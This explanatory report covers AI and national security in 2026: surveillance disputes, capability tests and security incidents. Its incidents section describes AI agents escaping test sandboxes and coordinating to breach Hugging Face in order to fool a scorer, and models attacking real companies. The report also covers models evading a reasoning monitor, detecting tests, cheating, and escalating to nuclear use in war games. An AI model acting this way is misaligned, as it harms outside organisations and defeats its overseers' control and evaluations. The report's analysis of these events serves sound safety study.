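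Democracies also use AI to search for people. In March 2025, US officials told reporters that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students so it could cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The students were an easier group to try this on because they had fewer legal protections than citizens.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

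In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, over a disagreement about surveillance and weapons. Anthropic had a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and its model Claude was running on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use and set a deadline in late February.

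Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He also considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable. Anthropic said it supported other military uses, including foreign intelligence work.

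Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for weapons with no human involvement or for mass surveillance of Americans, which they said was already illegal. They objected on principle, arguing that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces use a tool, and that a private company should not be able to veto a lawful operation. They also worried that a supplier's restrictions could hinder the armed forces at a critical moment.

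On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk. The government had previously reserved such measures for companies with links to foreign adversaries. Besides threatening the original contract, the label could force other defence contractors to stop using Claude in their military work.

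Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the label. She found that the government had probably punished the company illegally for criticising it in public. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel label that the Pentagon had issued under a different law, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The rulings let other agencies keep using Claude while the Pentagon could still exclude it from contracts. Both were preliminary, and neither decided who should set the limits on military AI.

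The dispute tests whether a supplier that enforces its own rules can safeguard against the misuse of state power. Anthropic kept its limits despite serious consequences, but OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI accepted the "all lawful uses" wording that Anthropic had rejected, but said that its contract also excluded mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If a government can replace a supplier within hours, one company's refusal protects citizens only when its competitors keep the same limits or the law imposes them on everyone.

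The Pentagon's argument also has some merit, since few people would want an unelected executive to decide which wars a democracy may fight. Clear laws on surveillance and autonomous weapons would address both concerns, because elected lawmakers would set the limits, and those limits would still apply if the Pentagon changed suppliers.

### Missed operations, votes and trust

OpenAI can find an influence operation only if the operators use its products. A group that runs a freely available model on its own computers leaves no record with any AI company. Cuts to US election defence also mean that fewer officials are looking. Investigators could still estimate how many operations they miss by comparing the results of independent searches. Suppose one team finds 20 operations and another finds 15, with 5 on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's cases, so its 15 are probably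 about a quarter of all operations, which puts the total at about 60. Together the teams found 30, so they would have missed about half. The estimate would be too low if the best-hidden operations are hard for everyone to find.

Effects on votes are easier to study than undetected operations, at least for television. Local stations often broadcast across state borders, so some people see dozens of ads about an election in which they cannot vote, while similar people in the next county see none. Researchers have compared such groups to measure the effects of ordinary political advertising. The same method could show whether AI-made attack ads change people's opinions of a candidate more than other attack ads do, but it would work poorly for online videos, which are not limited to a station's broadcast area.

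Of the possible harms, a general loss of trust would develop most slowly. Ridout worries that voters will conclude "I don't know what to believe anymore" and stop voting on the basis of facts. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that as people see more artificial media, they may become less able to tell what is true and may also care less about it. Politicians can exploit this distrust by dismissing real evidence. In August 2024, for example, Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was AI-generated.

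Americans' trust in institutions was already falling before these AI tools existed, so a further fall after 2026 would not by itself show that AI was the cause. Counting deepfakes would not show this either, and it would miss any harm that came from people doubting real footage. A better test would be to show the same people real news footage every year and ask whether they believe it. If their doubts grew fastest where campaigns had run the most deepfakes, that would be much stronger evidence of AI's effect than total advertising spending.

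## Tests and simulations of abilities that matter to national security

Researchers can test many of the abilities an attacker would need before anyone uses them in an attack. In 2026, AI models took over simulated company networks without human help, while in a laboratory trial, AI gave beginners in biology little measurable advantage. Test scores have risen fastest in software and cybersecurity, where a computer can check the answer. These scores are weaker evidence of how AI would perform in real attacks, where defenders fight back.

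### From a test score to a security judgement

Evaluators usually begin with a threat, such as a criminal group shutting down a hospital's computers. They divide the attack into steps and look for the one that stops most attackers today, because help with the other steps makes little difference. If a group has a 90 per cent chance of getting into the network, a 10 per cent chance of then taking control of the important machines, and an 80 per cent chance of doing serious damage from there, the whole attack succeeds about 7 per cent of the time. An AI system that made entry certain would raise this to only 8 per cent, but one that gave the group a 50 per cent chance of taking control of the machines would raise it to 36 per cent.

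The evaluators then give the model tasks that resemble the limiting step and compare its results with people's. Comparing the model with skilled professionals shows whether it could replace expertise that attackers lack, while an uplift trial shows how much it helps novices. Finally, the evaluators have to rely heavily on opinion to judge how much of the result would carry over to a real attack. If the test network has no alarms, for example, someone has to estimate how often alarms would have stopped the attack.

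A company needs more than an accurate estimate to decide what to do. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to weigh the benefits to defenders too.

### Breaking into simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their hacking ability since 2023. In its narrow tests, a model has to solve a single problem, such as finding hidden text by exploiting a software flaw. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models could complete about half of apprentice-level tasks by late 2025, up from around a tenth in early 2024. One model had also completed tasks that usually require a person with more than ten years' experience.

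Progress then sped up. UK AISI also measures cyber tasks by how long they take a human expert. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of 8 months the previous November. At the newer rate, the length increases about sixfold in a year, compared with nearly threefold at the older rate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded even the faster trend. They also scored close to 100 per cent in some of the tests, so those tests can't measure how much better the next model is.

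UK AISI's harder tests use cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to complete a long series of steps. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

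Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and six successes are consistent with a rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. Any success still matters, because an attacker can try again. At a true rate of 30 per cent, five independent attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

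Real defenders would make repeated attempts much harder. UK AISI notes that its ranges have no active defenders or defensive software, and no penalty for setting off an alert. The model also starts with access to the network. If defenders noticed half of the failed attempts, and shut the attacker out for good the first time they noticed one, a model with a 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt would have only a 46 per cent chance of ever succeeding, however many times it tried. The results are good evidence of a danger to small organisations with weak security, but they are little help in judging whether a model could get into a well-defended bank.

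The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests advanced models, has focused on comparing American and Chinese models. Its preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, used the same 32-step range. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5 on average. CAISI also combines test results into a single score. Every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solves half of a set of tasks would solve about 91 per cent of them with 400 more points. Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on only one set of 41 tasks, so it is less certain than the other models' scores.

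Nobody can withdraw a downloadable model once people have copied it, and users can remove its safeguards, so defenders have roughly as long to prepare as downloadable models take to catch up with the best ones. UK AISI estimated this gap at 4 to 7 months for cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months in its 2025 tests. That estimate predates the big improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the gap may have widened again.

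### Why biology trials disagree

AI models now do better than many specialists on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, contains difficult questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access scored about 22 per cent on questions chosen to match their specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent.

AI also helps novices answer such questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight sets of computer-based tasks to compare people with AI to people with only the internet. Ten participants without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with a science background and programming experience worked on longer coding problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

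*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found much less benefit from AI in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best AI models of mid-2025. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on tasks that together modelled making a virus, using a harmless substitute. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

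There were few successes, so this is weak evidence that AI gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The result is evidence against a very large benefit to novices from those models, but is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

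Part of the disagreement arises because experts write the questions in most knowledge tests, using the right technical terms, while a novice may not know which question to ask or may fail to spot a wrong answer. In the laboratory trial, AI frequently gave incorrect details for one task, and participants with AI requested the correct materials no more often than those without it. Laboratory work also involves skills that people learn more easily by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

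Trained biologists might gain more from an AI than novices do because they can check its suggestions, but they also already know much of what it could tell them. In a 2024 trial, OpenAI gave written biology tasks to 50 experts and 50 students, some of whom could use GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by about 0.9 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, and neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. An AI that gave a complete beginner no help could still help someone with a biology degree who lacked one particular skill. Evaluators therefore need to decide which of these people they are worried about before they choose a test.

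Hong and colleagues made some parts of their test easier than a real attempt would be. They supplied a working laboratory and materials, and the models had no safety classifiers to block dangerous requests. But newer models, better training in how to use them or software built for biologists could increase the benefit of using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as the worst case.

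### How long a task AI can complete alone

AI systems could not escape their operators' control, or take over AI research from people, unless they could carry out long tasks without help. METR, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this ability with a "time horizon". A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model itself usually works several times faster.

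METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how a model's time horizon is calculated. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of the successful attempts to estimate each task's length, then fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Success varies widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

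*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks, up from about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a pace that would multiply them by ten in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

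METR needed new tasks because the best models could already do nearly all the old ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the model succeeds half the time. Testers need plenty of tasks that the model fails in order to estimate it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them and estimated the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

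Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost over a million dollars before anyone tests a model.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every method tried. However, a consistent error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Fithian (2026) adds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that multiplying a horizon by the same factor does not always represent the same amount of progress.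 For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as those that take 30, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can usually score. The November update included some tasks that require judgement, and the models did worse on them. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

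*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with horizons based on data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use by their own staff. At 80 per cent reliability, Naam calculates, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as those for the same models at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. But Naam had to infer the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI ability, and some of the tasks that employees gave to AI may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, a gap that large is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as the ability to replace an employee for three days.

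The tidiness of METR's tasks matters less for judging some security risks than others. Breaking into a computer gives the attacker clear feedback, much as METR's tasks do, but running a long covert operation requires guessing what other people know and intend, which is closer to the work that AI still does badly.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Armed forces may also ask AI for advice in a crisis, so researchers have tested how language models behave in war games. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had AI agents run eight imaginary countries for two simulated weeks, and repeated the game with five language models. All five sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China.

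Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that Lamparth and colleagues found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts and easily swayed by how the scenario was framed. Payne, who works at King's College London, then ran games long enough that reputations could develop. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action at the same time, from 30 options ranging from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to imitate accidents.

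The table shows how often each model reached each level. Every model played 12 games against the others and both sides of one game against itself, so each model's percentages are based on 14 results.

| Model | Nuclear threats or displays | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
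| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, although it had already chosen very aggressive actions. Gemini chose its one all-out war deliberately. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who had tried only games without a deadline would have thought it more passive than it was. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but once a crisis approached nuclear use, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced.

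These rates do not predict how often AI would recommend nuclear weapons to a real government. The models played leaders in a game that one side would win, and in some scenarios they knew the turn on which defeat would become final. An AI adviser to a real government might summarise intelligence or list options for people who could reject them. The models may also have drawn on the fiction and strategy books in their training data, in which crises tend to escalate. No people played Payne's game, so it cannot show whether they would have been more careful under the same rules.

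The study is more useful as a warning about the models' reliability. If a deadline can turn a cautious model into an aggressive one, a few successful trials are not enough to justify using it for military advice. Researchers could test more directly how AI advice affects military decisions by running crisis exercises with officers, giving a random half of them an AI adviser, and comparing the two groups' decisions.

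### Errors that overstate or understate danger

| Flaw in the test | Effect on the estimated danger |
|---|---|
| No defenders, or materials supplied for free | Too high, because real attackers have to overcome these obstacles |
| Solutions available online | Too high, if the model copies an answer it could not have worked out |
| Weak prompts or a tight limit on computing power | Too low, because an attacker can spend longer getting good results |
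| Old models | Too low, if newer ones are better at the task |
| Safety filters switched off | Too high for ordinary users of a protected service, but not for people with a stolen or downloaded model |
| A model that recognises the test | Either |
| Few human comparisons | Either |

Models sometimes copy answers during tests, though this may not be common. CAISI searched the records of its tests on 40 hacking tasks and found three cases in which GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet and one in which o3 had. It found none among the eight or so other models it checked. Models can also cheat in other ways. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in a UK AISI study tried workarounds or prohibited actions. A success achieved by cheating overstates the skill that the task was meant to measure, but a model's willingness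 to ignore its instructions is also a separate danger.

Weak prompting makes tests understate a model's abilities. Testers have to connect a model to software that gives it tools and instructions, and this software can change the score. When METR switched to different software, o3's time horizon on the same tasks fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and METR found signs that the old software had suited o3 better. A state's hackers could spend months tuning a model for one target, while testers often have a few weeks to run all their tests.

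UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions to reduce this problem, giving them internet access and disabling some safety filters. This helps show the worst a model can do. To estimate what an ordinary criminal could get from a commercial chatbot, testers also have to try it with its filters on and measure how often people get past them.

Test results are harder to correct when a model detects that it is being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's output sometimes included remarks that it was probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the results will understate the danger. A war game could instead overstate the danger, because a model that treats the crisis as fiction might use nuclear weapons more freely than it would recommend them to a real president. Testers can make scenarios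 more realistic, but they cannot easily prove that a model treated one as real.

Human comparisons can also mislead in both directions. METR's contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day, so they may take longer than an experienced employee would, which would make the AI look better. But METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for those failures would raise the models' time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

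Outside testers also depend on companies for access to unreleased models and internal records. METR tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, without pay, under an agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR (2026) judged the model substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it probably could not fully automate AI research.

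METR later received much more information for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, since publishing such details could intensify a race, but the redactions leave governments and the public unable to check one of the year's most important measurements.

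## Security incidents involving deployed AI systems

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' computers during hacking tests. Spies and criminals have also used AI in deliberate attacks. The known harm is mostly stolen data and passwords. The companies that build the models supplied most of the evidence, and outsiders have checked only part of it.

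### Espionage and crime

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code, its AI programming tool, to spy on companies and governments. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports about 30 targets in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group ran the campaign. According to CircleID, only a handful of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Anthropic did not name the victims or say what data they might have lost.

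Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. If human labour limited the hackers, doing only 10 to 20 per cent of the work themselves could let them run five to ten times as many operations. But the human part may have been the hardest. Anthropic acknowledged in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the hackers had to check its results.

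Security specialists complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account, and that the company benefits from publicity about its models' capabilities. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic AI espionage disclosure*, the consultancy Thoughtworks described this scepticism but thought the case raised real security problems whatever Anthropic's commercial motives. The degree of automation and the link to the Chinese state are the hardest claims to verify, because outsiders would need Anthropic's logs.

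In May 2026 Google reported that a criminal group had used AI to find a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool and write code to exploit it. Semafor reported that this was the first time Google had seen AI involved in such an attack. Google stopped the group before a planned mass attack, according to the OECD incident monitor's entry *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026). The evidence that AI wrote the code includes features such as tutorial-style comments. These are reasonable but indirect evidence, and they do not show how much of the work the criminals did themselves.

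Anthropic has since described many smaller cases. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. These cases show that people tried to use Claude for harm, but any given attempt may have failed, or might have succeeded just as well without AI.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

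The most serious known case of AI systems exceeding their limits began with ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents must break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. In July 2026 OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents used flaws in a shared software server to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

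The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into systems belonging to users of two other services, and into OpenAI's network, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

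OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22 per cent) of the 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed.

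The agents could already produce the hidden codes without completing the tasks when they attacked Hugging Face. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject codes obtained that way. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the codes were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI's account puts more emphasis on the agents looking for solutions online. Some agents continued the attack after noting in their reasoning that it was probably unauthorised.

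People made the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents more likely, though nobody ordered it. OpenAI staff had seen an agent using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided not to stop the test. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting answers by unintended methods. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. Without them, outsiders cannot judge how far loose wording contributed.

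The outside investigation had limits too. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine the later break-in to OpenAI's own network. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR said the removals did not matter to its conclusions except where noted. The evidence of coordination is strong because it comes from the agents' messages and actions. The agents' motives are less certain because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced it.

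### Tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, from January 2026, in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

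Each test told Claude to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company and stated that it had no internet access. An outside testing firm had built the tests, and a configuration error left the connection open. The consequences differed:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used passwords from one of them to enter a security company's database.
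- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had noticed the break-in. These targets were real, unlike the simulated networks that UK AISI uses, and fairly basic techniques worked against them.

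The same testing firm, Irregular, made a similar error in tests for Meta and Google. In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company, and it promised a full account, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Google's incident happened in May but became public only in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported it. Google said Gemini treated the three sites it entered as part of the test, according to *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). In *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026), Google's Heather Adkins says the company had not disclosed the incident because "the model acted appropriately". Gemini reportedly took no information and stopped once it worked out that it was in the wrong systems.

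| Company | How the models reached the internet | Known harm to outsiders | How the case became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents exploited flaws in OpenAI's own server | Control of Hugging Face servers, stolen passwords and code | Hugging Face disclosed it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later |
| Anthropic | A configuration error left the connection open | Data taken and deleted at one company, 15 systems ran malicious code, break-ins elsewhere | Anthropic searched its records and published the results |
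| Meta | A configuration error left the connection open | Changes to one company's system | Meta confirmed a press report |
| Google | A configuration error left the connection open | Entry to three companies' systems, with no data reportedly taken | Google confirmed a press report four months after the test |

### Separating the open door from the model's behaviour

A configuration error let a model reach a real company, but it does not explain why the model attacked. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Anthropic changed its view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026). Mythos 5 had repeatedly described the internet as simulated in its reasoning, and Anthropic concluded that it had been wrong to treat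 such statements as proof of what the model believed.

Anthropic's researchers tested this by restarting the models partway through the recorded attacks with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that the internet was real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 break-in, but would have been less reliable with Mythos 5.

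In a simulated copy of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but it may not predict what these models would do to a real company.

In the experiments, Anthropic also tried a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. The monitor missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Other safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products would have blocked the attack.

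Two other cases make it harder to blame every incident on bad configuration. OpenAI's agents had to get past barriers to reach the internet, a difference that Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also notes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate UK AISI test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and still took unauthorised actions. Google's defence of Gemini is only partly convincing, because the model guessed a password to get into one of the companies before it stopped.

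In all these tests the developers had removed some safeguards and asked the models to hack something. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where customers do not ask for an attack. That is plausible, but these incidents can't be used to estimate how often it happens in ordinary use.

### More flaws than repairs

Defenders also use AI's hacking ability to find flaws before attackers do. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

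If attackers exploit a steady share of a growing number of flaws, they will exploit more flaws in total. At 1.4 per cent, they would exploit about 700 of 50,000 flaws and 1,400 of 100,000. The share for 2026 may also rise, because attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. However, most of these flaws existed before AI found them, and many may be too minor to be worth exploiting.

Anthropic keeps a public list of software flaws its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. The table assumes, for illustration, that maintainers fix 50 flaws a week and that no new reports arrive.

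| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share is marked as fixed? | 217 ÷ (217 + 4,866) | 4.3% |
| How long would the rest take to repair? | 4,866 ÷ 50 | 97 weeks |
| How many would remain after seven months? | 4,866 − (30 × 50) | 3,366 |
| How many would attackers exploit at the usual rate? | 4,866 × 1.4% | 68 |

UK AISI estimates that downloadable models trail the best ones in hacking ability by up to seven months. After seven months, many more people could search for the same flaws, and over two-thirds of the backlog would still be unresolved.

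The 4.3 per cent figure may understate how many flaws get repaired. Many of the reports may be recent, and maintainers may have repaired some flaws without anyone updating the ledger. Companies with enough staff can also speed up repairs. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Much of the world's software depends on small teams or volunteers who can't do that, so paying for repairs may now reduce risk more than paying to find more flaws.

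### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Such weaknesses can't be repaired one program at a time. The companies told the US government before the announcement, and did not publish their methods or name the algorithms. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses do not affect newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both plan to switch to those standards by the middle of 2027.

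Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of the country's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency saw no immediate threat. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but Bitcoin's price fell sharply.

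Nobody has reported an attack that uses these weaknesses. Two private companies apparently learned of a flaw in national infrastructure before the governments responsible for protecting it did. An intelligence agency could have known already and kept quiet, but the British description of the discovery as new makes this less likely. The companies had a strong reason to report the flaw because their own products depend on the same cryptography, whereas a criminal group or hostile state with a comparable model would have had a reason to exploit it secretly.

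Keeping the weaknesses secret gives defenders time but makes the danger harder to assess. Less than a week earlier, Anthropic had published separate results on lattice cryptography, which underlies some of the newer standards. An outside panel of cryptographers could study those results and concluded that they did not break the standards. For the unpublished weaknesses, a bank has to rely on the companies and the agencies they briefed, without knowing which of its systems are most exposed. The bank also cannot protect encrypted messages that others have already stored and may be able to read later.

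### Outages that AI may not have caused

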